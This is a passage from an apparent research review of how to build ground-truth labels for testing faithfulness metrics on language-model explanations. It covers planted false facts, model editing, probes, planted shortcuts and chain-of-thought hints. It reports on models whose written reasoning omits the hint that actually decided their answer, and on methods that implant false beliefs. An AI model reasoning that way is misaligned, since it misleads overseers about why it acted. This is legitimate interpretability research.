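Slocum and colleagues tested whether the false fact spread to tasks that depended on it indirectly, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. Prompted and finetuned models mostly used the false fact in these tasks, but models edited with AlphaEdit did not. This is a bad sign for labels based on MEMIT, although the comparison is indirect. The researchers had to break whole stories into single-sentence edits for AlphaEdit, and inserting a whole story is harder than changing one person's occupation.

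They also challenged the models, for example by having a second model argue against the false fact over four turns. Prompted models often gave up the fact, while finetuned models usually defended it. Even finetuning produced fragile results when the false fact contradicted basic knowledge, as with the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

Finally, Slocum and colleagues used probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activations to separate true statements from false ones. A standard probe classed most prompted and finetuned falsehoods as true. A stricter probe, trained to pick out implanted falsehoods, caught most of them. It missed only finetuned falsehoods: all of those about events after the model's training data ended, and three of the five about earlier events. They caution that detecting a difference does not prove that the model disbelieves the falsehoods,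 since the probe may respond to traces left by the training.

A label concerns a single answer, which the model can derive from a fact even if it would give up that fact when challenged a moment later. The results on related tasks therefore matter more here than whether the model defends the fact in an argument, and they support using in-context editing, as Zaman and Srivastava do. But their prompts contain plain "New Fact" lines rather than the most persuasive of 20 attempts.

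Plainly stating a false fact in the prompt may have much less effect. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, put false facts in a tag in the system prompt of Qwen3-8B. Across 80 facts, with eight responses for each, the unmodified model went along with the false fact in 30% of responses. It did so without citing the prompt as its source in only 8%.

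Sutradhar and Roger also examined the model's middle layers with a Jacobian lens, a tool that translates internal activations into words, and counted words such as "false" and "wrong". These words appeared much more often when the tag contained a false fact than when there was no fact. The unmodified model rarely wrote answers that accepted the false fact, so they had it read answers from a version trained to accept such facts. The results were similar when the model read only the prompt.

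The 30% does not apply directly to Zaman and Srivastava's experiments. Their prompt instructs the model to acknowledge and use the new facts, which probably raises the rate. A model might then reason, "I have to treat Rihanna as a researcher here, so the answer is No." The researcher explanation leaves out the instruction but reports the fact that decided the answer. The labels can therefore still be correct if evidence shows that the model doesn't believe the edited fact, as long as it uses it.

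Sutradhar and Roger made prompted facts more effective by training the model on documents about thousands of false facts, each document preceded by a tag stating the fact. With 10,000 training facts, the share of responses to simple questions that accepted a new fact without citing the prompt rose from 9% to 86%. Rewarding the model for not mentioning the tag raised the share further, but they warn that this may teach the model only to stop mentioning its source. That would be a serious drawback in a study of faithfulness, because the model would be learning to omit part of its reasoning.

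### Did the model use the edited fact?

The researcher copy could answer "No" without using the fact that Rihanna is a researcher. The edit may have weakened the model's association between Rihanna and singing, in which case "No" reflects the loss of the old fact. This is more plausible because a researcher can also be a singer, so a model that only added the new occupation to what it knew should still answer "Yes".

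Asking the model for Rihanna's occupation would not show whether it reasons as its label says, because a model can use a fact on one question and not on another. For example, Slocum and colleagues finetuned a model that used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems but identified the law as false when they asked it to criticize a text that stated it.

On FactCheck, an unedited model should answer "Yes", so a "No" shows that the edit had at least some effect. The other three tasks lack this check because their edits don't change the right answer. For example, a list of an apple, a dog and a grape contains two fruits if the apple is a fruit and the dog is not, and still two if the dog is a fruit and the apple is not. A copy that ignored the edit making the dog a fruit would still answer 2, but it would have counted the apple, so the explanation labeled unfaithful would be the faithful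 one.

MEMIT's developers chose which layers to edit by finding where the model recalls facts, which might seem to avoid this problem. If an edit replaces a fact where the model stores it, the model should use the replacement wherever it would have used the original. Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested the link between location and editing on 652 facts that GPT-J knew, in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023). They used causal tracing, Meng and colleagues' method for choosing those layers, to estimate how much each layer contributed to recalling each fact. They then edited the facts at various layers, mainly with ROME, which works like MEMIT but changes only one layer.

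They scored an edit by how much it raised the probability of the new answer, as a share of the largest possible rise:

rewrite score = (probability after − probability before) / (1 − probability before)

An edit that raises the probability from 0.20 to 0.60 scores 0.40 / 0.80 = 0.50. If location mattered, edits would score higher at layers where tracing had found the fact. At layer 6, the usual choice for GPT-J, the correlation between tracing results and edit scores was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in scores, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. The average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so edits worked well even where tracing had found little.

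Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information from other layers. If so, the old fact may remain in the model after a successful edit and determine the model's answers to questions that differ from the editing prompts. They did not test this on reasoning questions, and their largest model had 6 billion parameters. But their results undermine the argument that MEMIT's labels must be right because MEMIT edits the place where the model stores the fact.

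### Is the rival explanation unfaithful?

Both of the Rihanna explanations end with "not singer". If the edit only weakened the old fact, this shared part is the reason for the "No", and neither occupation affected it. The two explanations are then equally faithful, but the benchmark still counts one ranking as right and the other as wrong. The same can happen in multi-hop reasoning. A model may use only the fact that Baldwin has fewer children than Eastwood's seven, which is true whether the explanation gives him three or four.

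The rival explanation can also become the model's reason during the test, because metrics for chains of thought have the model read the explanation before it answers. When the researcher copy reads "Rihanna is a lawyer, not singer" and answers "No", it may be relying on what it has just read. The explanation would then be faithful to that answer, despite its label, and a high score would be correct. This is more likely when the edit is shallow. Slocum and colleagues found that models often abandon prompted facts when challenged, although one contradictory sentence is a milder challenge than a four-turn debate. Post-hoc explanations avoid the problem because the model answers first.

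### Agreement with the prompt

On FactCheck pairs with in-context editing, a metric can succeed just by detecting agreement with the prompt. Researchers could test whether it also detects faithfulness by adding an irrelevant fact to the prompt. For example, the prompt could state that Rihanna is a researcher and lives in Oslo. The rival explanation could then be "No, Rihanna lives in Oslo", which agrees with the prompt but is no reason to deny that she is a singer. A metric that detects only agreement should score the two explanations about equally. However, this rival is less plausible than the original one, so the pair is less well matched.

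The perplexity check has a related weakness. The share of pairs in which the faithful explanation has the lower perplexity is also the diagnosticity of a metric that ranks explanations by perplexity. On FactCheck, that share was higher than the diagnosticity of filler tokens, the best metric Zaman and Srivastava tested. Perplexity would therefore have ranked first on this task, even though it does not measure why the model gave its answer.

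This doesn't prove that the filler-tokens metric works by detecting expected text. But repeating the prompt probably helps the faithful explanation on both the perplexity check and the filler-token score. If so, the two results are not independent evidence. Researchers could check for this by including perplexity in the benchmark as a baseline, and by comparing a metric's diagnosticity on pairs with large and small differences in perplexity.

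### Several accounts of the same behavior

The researcher copy's "No" has at least two possible explanations: the model used the new occupation, or it lost the old one. The evidence does not settle which is right, a problem philosophers call underdetermination. Looking inside the model may not settle it either. Mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies models' internal workings, often searches for a circuit, a small part of the network that reproduces a behavior. But more than one circuit can reproduce the same behavior, and researchers can interpret the same circuit in more than one way.

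In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) found many valid interpretations of a network small enough to search exhaustively. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits that reproduced its behavior perfectly, with an average of 535.8 valid interpretations each. XOR can be computed as "at least one input is 1, but not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". These produce the same outputs through different steps, so an explanation that is faithful under one interpretation may be unfaithful under another.

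Large language models may have fewer valid interpretations than small networks do. Méloux and colleagues found fewer valid interpretations in networks they trained on several logic functions at once, at least up to four functions, and language models learn many tasks. They accept that their networks are toy models, but argue that anyone who thinks this ambiguity disappears at larger scales should show why.

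Some evidence comes from real language models. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) stud
ied questions that require an intermediate step, such as one that leads from *The Lion King* to its main character, Simba, and then to Scar. While a model answered the full question, Yavuz replaced the activations of 12 neurons with those from a simpler question whose answer was Simba. In most cases the model then ranked Simba above Scar.

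Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons. The table counts the questions on which two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the preferred answer, out of those on which the full group could:

| Model | Questions with two separate subsets |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 3 of 10 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 7 of 10 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 7 of 8 |

The samples are small, and Yavuz identified the separate subsets from the models' scores for the two answers without checking what the models would write. Different neurons may also carry the same information, so this is weaker evidence of conflicting accounts than the XOR result.

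The usual measure of a circuit's quality, confusingly also called faithfulness, can't resolve the ambiguity. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, defines this measure as the share of the full model's behavior that the circuit recovers. If the full model favors the right answer by 4 points, the circuit by 3, and a model with every component disabled by 0, the circuit scores 0.75. Several circuits can score close to 1, and two of them may barely overlap. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) calls this "strong circuit non-uniqueness".

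A model may also handle different questions in different ways. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) points out that standard methods return one circuit for a whole task without checking whether the model processes every example the same way. Editing labels rely on a similar assumption. A model might use the new occupation when the question is about Rihanna but only lose the old one when it is about someone else. An average over the whole task would hide this difference.

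In *Position*, a paper about causal claims in interpretability, Lin and Liu (2026) separate two questions that researchers often merge: what changed when they intervened on the model, and why that change is evidence for one mechanism rather than another. Answering the second requires assumptions, such as that the intervention did not activate another pathway. None of the ten papers Lin and Liu examined had a section setting out such assumptions, although six discussed them in part. A second review, of thirty papers, also found no such section, but its coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details. Lin and Liu chose their papers deliberately, so these counts don't measure how common the omission is across the field.

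They ask researchers to state their assumptions, test at least one, and explain what would follow if it failed. Zaman and Srivastava partly do this by stating what they assume about each pair and checking whether the edits worked. But they do not test whether the model used the edited fact to answer the question.

Underdetermination affects a label only when the plausible accounts of the model's reasoning disagree about it. If two circuits both carry the information that Rihanna is a researcher, the researcher explanation is more faithful whichever circuit the model used. Méloux and colleagues mention a pragmatic view that an explanation need not be unique if it lets people predict or control the model. That view is enough to defend a label if every plausible account includes the edited fact, but not if one of them involves only the loss of the old fact.

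### How far the defenses reach

One defense of editing labels is that diagnosticity only requires one explanation to be more faithful than the other, not perfectly faithful. This is a good answer to the complaint that the researcher explanation omits the instruction to use the new facts, because the lawyer explanation omits it too and also gets the occupation wrong. The defense fails when both explanations are equally faithful, as they would be if the model had only lost the old fact, and when the model ignored the edit, in which case the labels are reversed. It also covers only comparisons within a pair. Sensitivity and specificity require a label for each explanation on its own, so someone would have to decide whether the researcher explanation is faithful enough without the instruction.

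Another defense is that switching from in-context editing to MEMIT made no significant difference outside FactCheck. If two such different methods agreed, that would be good evidence against any explanation that applies to only one of them, such as the new fact being in the prompt. But the scores of individual metrics changed too much to count as agreement. Even perfect agreement would not rule out a fault that both methods share, such as displacing an old fact without getting the model to use the new one.

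### Checks that would strengthen a label

The simplest addition would be to ask each copy about a consequence of its new fact, such as whether Rihanna's work is more likely to appear in a scientific journal or a court record. The researcher copy should choose the journal and the lawyer copy the court record, whereas a copy that had only lost the old fact should favor neither. Researchers could drop the pairs that fail and report how many they dropped. A pass would show that the model can reason from the new fact, but not that it did so when answering the original question.

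Reversing the edit tests whether the edit caused the answer. This means deleting the "New Fact" line for in-context editing and subtracting the weight change for MEMIT. On FactCheck, the answer should return to "Yes". On the other three tasks, the answer should be the same with or without the edit, so researchers would have to look for changes in the answer's probability or use a consequence question.

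Reversal can't distinguish between using the new fact and losing the old one, because it undoes both. Changing the content of the edit can. Suppose researchers edit another copy so that Rihanna is an opera soprano, and ask again whether she is a singer:

| What the model does | Answer after the researcher edit | Answer after the soprano edit |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the new occupation | No | Yes |
| Only loses the old fact | No | No |
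| Ignores the edit | Yes | Yes |

Only a model that uses the new occupation should give different answers after the two edits, provided the edits are about equally strong. If the soprano edit were much weaker, a model might lose the old fact after the researcher edit but keep it after the soprano edit. Its answers would then differ, and it would pass without using either new occupation.

Tracing the edit's effect through the model would give more direct evidence. In activation patching, researchers run a model on one input, copy some of its internal values into a run on another input, and see whether the output changes. Mueller and colleagues prefer this to adding noise or setting values to zero, because the model really produces the copied values. With in-context editing, the two inputs could be the soprano and researcher prompts. If the model uses the new occupation, copying the values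 that represent it from the soprano run into the researcher run should change "No" to "Yes". The lawyer prompt would work for the question about journals and court records, but not for this one, because the answer is "No" in both the lawyer and researcher runs.

Patching needs careful controls. In another experiment, Yavuz set 12 selected neurons in Qwen3-0.6B to zero while the model answered questions about capital cities. This cut its preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. Replacing the selected neurons' values with those from other capital questions also had almost no effect, because the values hardly varied between questions. The neurons therefore seemed to affect the answers without holding information about particular capitals. A study of the Rihanna edit should also copy values from an edit about someone else, to check that they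 don't have the same effect.

Disabling components can mislead in the same way. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) tested circuits made of attention heads and MLP blocks across six tasks and five models, and found that disabling a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by about as much as disabling a different task's circuit. Circuits made of individual neurons were more task-specific, and overlapped only between closely related tasks.

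A patch that has the predicted effect may not identify the route the model normally uses. Lin and Liu describe an experiment by Makelov and colleagues that patched the internal direction thought to represent a feature. The model's behavior changed as expected, but it also did so when a different direction, at right angles to the first, was activated. Researchers who think they have found how the Rihanna edit produces the answer should therefore also block that route. If the answer is still "No", the edit must be acting in some other way as well, possibly through the loss of the old fact.

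## Labels from causes planted in training or in the prompt

Editing replaces a fact in a trained model, but the model may not use the new fact when it reasons. Researchers can also build the cause of an answer into a model during training, or put it in the prompt as a hint. Some of these methods determine the model's whole computation, and others determine only one influence on it. Labels are more certain when the method determines more of the computation, but the model is then less like the ones people use.

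### Random heat-maps

The simplest unfaithful explanations, such as random heat-maps, require no planted cause. Chan and colleagues paired random heat-maps with heat-maps from four attribution methods, two of which they used in two versions each. They argue that the methods' heat-maps are very likely to be more faithful than the random ones because the methods examine the model's behavior.

Comparing explanations with random noise is a weak test of a metric, because an explanation can be unfaithful without being random. For example, someone could make a heat-map by highlighting every word on a list of emotional words, without running the classifier. If the classifier relies on punctuation, this heat-map is unfaithful, but it looks sensible. A metric that merely rewarded emotional words could do well on the test against random heat-maps and still give this one a high score.

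The faithful class may also favor some metrics. One of the four methods, word omission, scores each word by how much the answer's probability falls when the word is removed. Comprehensiveness, the metric that performed best, uses nearly the same calculation for the highest-scoring words, so testing it on these heat-maps is partly circular.

When a metric is tested against random heat-maps, a poor result is more informative than a good one. Zhao and Aletras found that their softer version of comprehensiveness, which partly erases words instead of deleting them, ranked the real heat-map above the random one in 52.9% of pairs. Their softer version of sufficiency did so in 46.2%. Ties may have lowered these figures, but metrics that perform this close to chance against random heat-maps are unlikely to detect an explanation that is plausible but invented.

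### Models that run a known algorithm

At the other extreme, researchers can use a model whose whole computation they know, such as linear regression, which Chan and colleagues suggest for future work. If a model predicts a price as 3 × size − 2 × age, researchers can calculate each feature's contribution directly from the formula.

Mueller and colleagues similarly trained a neural network to carry out a task through a circuit they had specified, following an earlier benchmark called InterpBench. The network completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", where the answer is "Mary". Because they know which connections belong to the circuit, they can score a circuit-finding method by AUROC, which here is the chance that the method ranks a random connection inside the circuit above a random one outside it.

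These labels apply to connections, but a known algorithm could also supply labels for explanations in words. If the built-in algorithm picks the name that occurs only once, then "Mary is the only name that appears once" is a faithful explanation and "Mary is the first name in the sentence" is not, even though both statements are true and lead to the right answer. Distinguishing the two would be a harder test for a metric than distinguishing a faithful explanation from random text.

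The labels are correct only if the training worked and the model doesn't also use connections outside the intended circuit. A larger concern is that a metric that works on such a model might not work on an ordinary one. *AttributionLab* (2023) tests feature attribution in a fully synthetic setting, which it presents as a laboratory for examining methods before deployment. It acknowledges that this setting may appear primitive next to real datasets and the networks trained on them. Failing such a test shows that a metric has a serious fault, but a metric that passes still needs testing on realistic models.

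### Decision rules trained into a language model

*Self-Interpretability* (2025) fixes less of the computation but works with language models. The study generated random weights for the attributes of a choice and fine-tuned models on many example decisions that followed those weights. It measured how far each model had adopted the weights, then asked the model how heavily it would weigh each attribute.

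For example, a model might be trained to score apartments as 3 × quiet + 1 × light and choose the one with the higher score. If apartment A rates 4 for quiet and 3 for light, and apartment B rates 6 for quiet and 5 for light, A scores 15 and B scores 23. Quiet accounts for 6 of the 8 points between them, so the explanation "I chose B mainly because it is quieter" is faithful. Because B is both quieter and brighter, a reader who didn't know the weights could not tell that explanation from the unfaithful one, "I chose B mainly because it is brighter."

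Random weights also prevent a model from guessing its own rule from general knowledge. If researchers trained a model to prefer cheap apartments, it could report this preference just by describing what most people want. *Self-Interpretability* found that the models could report their random weights effectively. Further training made the reports more accurate, even for weights that the fine-tuning had not shaped.

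The labels are correct only if a model whose choices fit the weights reaches them by weighing the attributes. But a model could make many of the same choices by a different process, such as choosing the quieter apartment whenever the difference in noise is large and considering light only when that difference is small. A report of general weights also isn't an explanation of a particular choice. To test metrics with such models, researchers would have to write or collect explanations of individual choices and check that the weights predict each choice well.

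### Shortcuts planted in training data

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the right label in the training data but has nothing to do with the task. Shortcuts arise by accident in real datasets, and a model that relies on one can look accurate until it is tested on data without the shortcut. When researchers plant a shortcut themselves, they know what a heat-map should highlight.

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, planted three kinds in datasets for text classification. They inserted invented tokens into copies of existing texts and set the label by the tokens, whatever the text said:

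- **Single token:** the token #0 means label 0, and #1 means label 1.
- **Token in context:** #0 and #1 determine the label only if a third special token is also present.
- **Ordered pair:** both tokens appear, and the one that comes first determines the label.

They mixed these examples with the original data, making each training set 20% larger, and ran two checks. First, the trained model had to classify new texts containing the shortcut almost perfectly, and all the models got at least 99.7% right. Second, a model trained only on the original data had to score no better than chance on the same texts, and it scored 50%. The checks show that the model learned the shortcut and that nothing else in those texts would have given it the answers.

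Bastings and colleagues then measured what share of the shortcut tokens each attribution method ranked at the top. The table gives results on short film reviews for BERT, which is a transformer like current language models, and for an LSTM, an older design that processes text in sequence. Gradient length measures how strongly the output responds to small changes in a word's representation. Gradient × input multiplies the gradient by that representation.

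| Method | Model | Single token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient length | BERT | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Gradient length | LSTM | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Gradient × input | BERT | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| Gradient × input | LSTM | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 |

The two methods rank in opposite order on the two models. Results on single tokens also don't carry over to pairs, where a score of 0.50 can mean that the method finds one of the two tokens and ranks the other low. All the figures come from a single training run.

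These results also make the "faithful" labels in the random heat-map experiments less reliable. Chan and colleagues made some of the heat-maps they labeled faithful by averaging the gradient over the parts of a word's representation. In BERT, this method ranked the single planted token first only about 40% of the time. That is much better than chance for a review of about 20 words, but many of the heat-maps it produces are not faithful.

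### Learning a shortcut only in part

A model may ignore a planted feature, or combine it with others, if the rest of the input also predicts the label. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) reports this problem in an earlier dataset of dogs and birds, where the background always matched the animal. The earlier researchers had shown that their model could classify the images from the background alone, and concluded that a correct heat-map should highlight only the background. Zhou and colleagues trained a model on the same data and found that it was accurate with the background alone, the animal alone or both. Nobody could say which it used on a complete image, so there was no firm basis for treating a heat-map of only the background as correct.

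They make a similar objection to *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang, 2019), which compares attribution methods on models trained so that the relative importance of features is supposedly known. A model trained to classify backgrounds can rely entirely on the background even when the foreground object also predicts the answer. A heat-map that ignored the object would then be right, but the benchmark would count it as wrong.

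Zhou and colleagues force the model to use the plant by making the rest of the input less informative. In a task with two classes, they keep each original label with probability *r* and flip it otherwise. They then plant a feature, such as a watermark, according to the new label. Without the watermark, no model can have an expected accuracy above

p* = max(r, 1 − r)

When *r* is 0.5, the original image carries no information about the label, so a model that gets 95% right must be using the watermark. A model could beat p* by luck on a small test set. With ten images, for example, guessing gets at least 80% right about 5% of the time, but the chance of this is negligible with a few hundred images.

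When *r* is higher, the model can use both the image and the watermark. At *r* = 0.8, an accuracy of 95% still proves that the model uses the watermark, but not that it uses nothing else. Zhou and colleagues work out how much credit the watermark should get using the Shapley value, a standard way to divide a model's performance fairly among its features. For a perfect classifier, the watermark's share is at least 1.5 − *r*, or 70% at *r* = 0.8. The label is then a range from 70% to 100%, so a heat-map that gives the watermark 75% can't be called wrong.

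They add that a model can use the absence of a planted feature. If only positive images have a watermark in one corner, the model may classify an image as negative because that corner is empty. A faithful heat-map should therefore highlight the corner in both classes.

With *r* at 0.5, heat-maps of accurate image models should have put nearly all their weight on the altered region, but none of the five methods did so consistently. The best, SHAP, put an average of 69% of its weight there when the region covered 40% of the image. Zhou and colleagues also changed every article in a set of beer reviews to "the" or "a" according to the label. The classifier was over 97% accurate. Researchers sometimes read attention weights as importance scores, but the articles received only 8.6% of the classifier's total attention weight, slightly more than their 7.9% share of the words.

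Both studies score attribution methods, but the same labels could also test a faithfulness metric. The metric should score a heat-map of the planted words higher than one that highlights plausible words the model had no reason to use. Shortcuts are less suitable for testing explanations of longer reasoning, because they determine which part of the input matters but not what the model does with it.

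### Effects measured on generated texts

*LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) controls how each text is generated and leaves the model under study unchanged. It tests explanations of how much a concept, such as gender or experience, influenced a model's output. Earlier benchmarks had people rewrite texts with one concept changed, which is expensive and gives only an imperfect reference.

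*LIBERTy* starts from a structural causal model, a set of explicit rules for how each concept depends on others. For a CV, the rules might make experience depend on age, and job title depend on experience. The researchers change experience, use the rules to update every concept that depends on it, and have a language model write the new CV. They then compare the studied model's outputs for the original and new CVs. If the probability of an interview rises from 0.40 to 0.65, the reference effect of experience for that pair is 0.25.

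The collection covers disease detection, CV screening and the prediction of workplace violence. Toker and colleagues evaluated explanation methods across five models and found substantial room for improvement. They also found that proprietary language models responded markedly less to demographic concepts, which they attribute to training meant to reduce bias. It would often be wrong to explain such a model's output by assuming that gender had affected it.

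The method assumes that the two texts differ only in ways that follow from the changed concept. But a language model that adds experience to a CV might also make it sound more confident, and the measured effect would then include the effect of tone. Even a correctly measured effect doesn't show how the model being explained used the concept. Experience could have influenced its decision directly or through the job title, and an explanation describing either route would fit the same effect of 0.25.

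### Hints in the prompt

Of the causes planted in training or in the prompt, a hint determines the least of the model's reasoning. The hint-mention check described earlier labels a chain of thought unfaithful if the model switches to the hinted option and the chain doesn't mention the hint. Turpin and colleagues used this check in 2023 and concluded that chains of thought are systematically unfaithful. Chen and colleagues used it in 2025 but considered chains of thought useful for monitoring models, though not sufficient on their own.

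*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, also by Zaman and Srivastava, repeats the experiment with three hints. The first is a sentence giving a Stanford professor's opinion. The second is a tag of metadata that contains an answer. In the third, black squares mark the right option in several worked examples and the hinted option in the real question. The table shows the results for gemma-3-4b-it, a model with 4 billion parameters, on 2,376 school science questions from the ARC-Easy dataset:

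| Hint | Switched to the hinted option | Labeled unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| Professor | 1,427 | 1,181 (83%) |
| Metadata | 2,282 | 2,272 (99.6%) |
| Black squares | 69 | 69 (100%) |

The method can label a chain only when the answer switches, so the number of usable cases depends on how often a hint changes the model's answer. The metadata tag changed 96% of gemma's answers, too many to be explained by chance. The black squares changed only 3%, and many of those answers might have changed for other reasons, since any change to a prompt can alter a low-confidence answer.

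To estimate how many switches to the hinted option would have happened without the hint, researchers can count the switches to unhinted options. Suppose each question has four options and 60 answers move to the two options that are neither the original answer nor the hinted one. That is about 30 per option, so about 30 of the 69 switches to the hinted option might have happened anyway. Chen and colleagues use a correction of this kind. It assumes that switches unrelated to the hint spread evenly over the options, which is doubtful when the hint is correct, because the model may have solved the problem on its second attempt.

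### Do other metrics confirm the labels?

Zaman and Srivastava reject the other assumption behind the labels, that a faithful explanation would mention the hint. They accept that some chains of thought are unfaithful, but deny that omitting the hint proves a chain unfaithful. Their paper's title is a reply to Barez and colleagues, who argue that chains of thought are neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability.

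In their first experiment, they took chains that the hint method had labeled unfaithful and applied the binary filler-token test, which passes a chain if replacing it with "..." changes the answer. Many passed. If the hint labels are right, these chains are errors by the filler-token test, so the same counts also give its sensitivity:

| Model, hint and dataset | Labeled unfaithful | Passed by filler tokens | Sensitivity if the labels are right |
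|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-32B, black squares, OpenbookQA | 65 | 47 | 28% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, black squares, ARC-Easy | 95 | 58 | 39% |
| gemma-3-4b, professor, ARC-Easy | 1,181 | 531 | 55% |
| gemma-3-4b, professor, StrategyQA | 83 | 0 | 100% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, metadata, OpenbookQA | 471 | 1 | 99.8% |

Zaman and Srivastava read such counts as evidence against the labels, but someone who trusted the labels would read them as evidence against the filler-token test. The counts alone can't show which reading is right. They also don't measure specificity, because the experiment left out the chains that mentioned the hint.

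The unlearning test by Tutek and colleagues gives a different pattern. It passes a chain if making the model forget any one of its steps changes the answer. It passed 32 of 34 chains for Llama-3.2-3B with the professor hint on OpenbookQA, but none of 83 for gemma on StrategyQA. The test applies only when the model gives the hinted answer even without writing a chain. The hint could then produce the answer without the written reasoning, although the reasoning may still draw on the same knowledge.

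Neither test detects omissions well. For example, the filler-token test passed the biased chain in the pen problem, even though the chain left out the source of the bias.

The labels also depend on a language model that judges whether each chain acknowledges the hint. On 100 chains that people had annotated, it agreed with them 80 times, with a precision of 36% and a recall of 31%. These figures imply that it recognized only 5 of the 16 chains that acknowledged the hint. Always answering "no" would have been correct 84 times. Some chains labeled unfaithful therefore did acknowledge the hint, which may explain why other metrics rated them faithful. Zaman and Srivastava repeated the tests using only chains that contained no hint-related words and found the same overall trends.

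### More attempts to mention the hint

Zaman and Srivastava suggest that a chain may leave out the hint because it has to compress the model's computation into a short text. To test this, they generated 128 chains for each question and calculated faithful@k, the chance that at least one of *k* chains mentions the hint. If *n* chains led to the hinted answer and *c* of those mentioned the hint, then

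faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* chains from *n*. With the professor hint, the average for gemma came close to 0.9 at *k* = 16. With the metadata tag and the black squares, the smaller models' scores hardly rose. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that much of the supposed unfaithfulness under the professor hint is incompleteness, since a model that could never report the hint would not start doing so with more attempts.

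A rising curve is weak evidence for this, because faithful@k must rise with *k* whenever some chains mention the hint and others don't. If 4 of 40 chains mention it, faithful@1 is 0.10 and faithful@16 is 0.88, whether the other 36 chains are incomplete or thoroughly unfaithful.

Zaman and Srivastava acknowledge the objection that faithful@k may just select lucky attempts. They reply that luck would produce similar growth for every type of hint, apart from differences in the starting rate. But those differences can make one curve steep and another flat. Over 16 independent attempts, the chance of at least one mention of the hint is 81% if the chance per attempt is 10%, but only 1.6% if it is 0.1%.

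The experiment also varied the number of chains rather than their length, because models told to write more may stop early and forcing them to continue may produce unnatural text. The results therefore can't show that a tight limit on length caused the omissions. Better evidence comes from Chua and Evans, cited in the paper, who found that models trained to reason at length mention hints more often, though such models differ in other ways too.

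### Can an unmentioned hint act through the text?

Their strongest experiment uses causal mediation analysis, which separates the effect of a hint that passes through the chain of thought from the effect that bypasses it. Let *x* be the original question and *c* the chain written for it, and let *x*ₕ and *c*ₕ be the question with the hint and the chain written for that. If *p* is the probability of the hinted answer, then

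direct effect = p(xₕ, c) − p(x, c)

indirect effect = p(x, cₕ) − p(x, c)

averaged over all questions. The direct effect adds the hint but keeps the old chain. The indirect effect keeps the hint out of the prompt but has the model read the chain written under its influence. In the pen problem, suppose a professor's hint favors B, which has a probability of 0.05 with the original question and chain. Adding only the hint raises it to 0.15, and substituting only the new chain raises it to 0.70. The direct effect is 0.10 and the indirect effect is 0.65, so most of the influence passes through the text, even if the text never mentions the professor.

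With the professor hint, the indirect effect was significantly above zero for all three smaller models on all three datasets. The direct effect was significantly larger than the indirect effect for gemma on two datasets, while the indirect effect was larger for Llama-3-8B on two. The type of hint made a clearer difference, as the direct effect was usually larger with the metadata tag and the indirect effect was usually larger with the black squares. Qwen-3-32B was an exception, because its chains under the metadata tag slightly lowered the probability of the hinted answer.

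Example chains show how a hint can affect the answer through the written reasoning. In one, the model reinterpreted an "electrical path" as a physical path that had to stay unobstructed, which helped justify the hinted option. In others, it introduced false statements or skipped options it had previously considered. Zaman and Srivastava also decoded the models' internal activations into words as the models wrote. Words related to the hint often appeared in the decoded output when they were absent from the text, including at the start of numbered steps. This suggests that the hint was influencing the reasoning as the model wrote it, although the decoding alone doesn't prove that.

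The indirect effect shows that the text can lead a model to the hinted answer, B. But even if the first model had already chosen B and invented an argument to justify it, that argument could persuade a second model that hasn't seen the hint. A chain that ends with "so the answer is B" could have the same effect, because the second model only has to copy the last line. Removing such statements before the test would give a better estimate of what the reasoning contributes.

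### Incomplete or unfaithful

The same text can be an incomplete explanation in one case and an unfaithful one in another. Suppose a model sees the professor's hint towards B and writes that the discount applies only to orders of more than ten pens, so the price is 15 dollars:

| What happened | The explanation |
|---|---|
| The hint made the model misread the rule, and the misreading led it to B | Incomplete: the stated reason operated, but its source is missing |
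| The hint alone decided the answer, and the model wrote the argument to fit | Unfaithful: the stated reason did not produce the answer |
| The model misread the rule without any influence from the hint | Faithful: it leaves out nothing that mattered |

The hint method gives all three the same label. To separate the first two, researchers can leave the hint in the prompt and remove the argument from the chain. If the model returns to its original answer, the hint probably acted through the argument. If it still answers B, the argument wasn't necessary for that answer. The filler-token test removes the argument by replacing the text, and the direct-effect measurement removes it by substituting the original chain.

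These tests support the labels for some hints more than for others. When Llama-3.3-70B followed the metadata tag on OpenbookQA, removing its chain of thought changed only 1 of 471 answers, which suggests that the tag decided nearly all of them and that "unfaithful" is a reasonable label. When Qwen-3-32B followed the black squares, removing the chain changed 47 of 65 answers, so many of those chains may be incomplete accounts of reasoning the model used.

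Zaman and Srivastava say their measures can't identify a harder case, in which a model follows several lines of reasoning at once, only one of which involves the hint, and writes down a different one. Each written step might describe something the model did, but the explanation would omit the line that decided the answer. To identify such cases, researchers would need a model whose active lines of reasoning they already knew.

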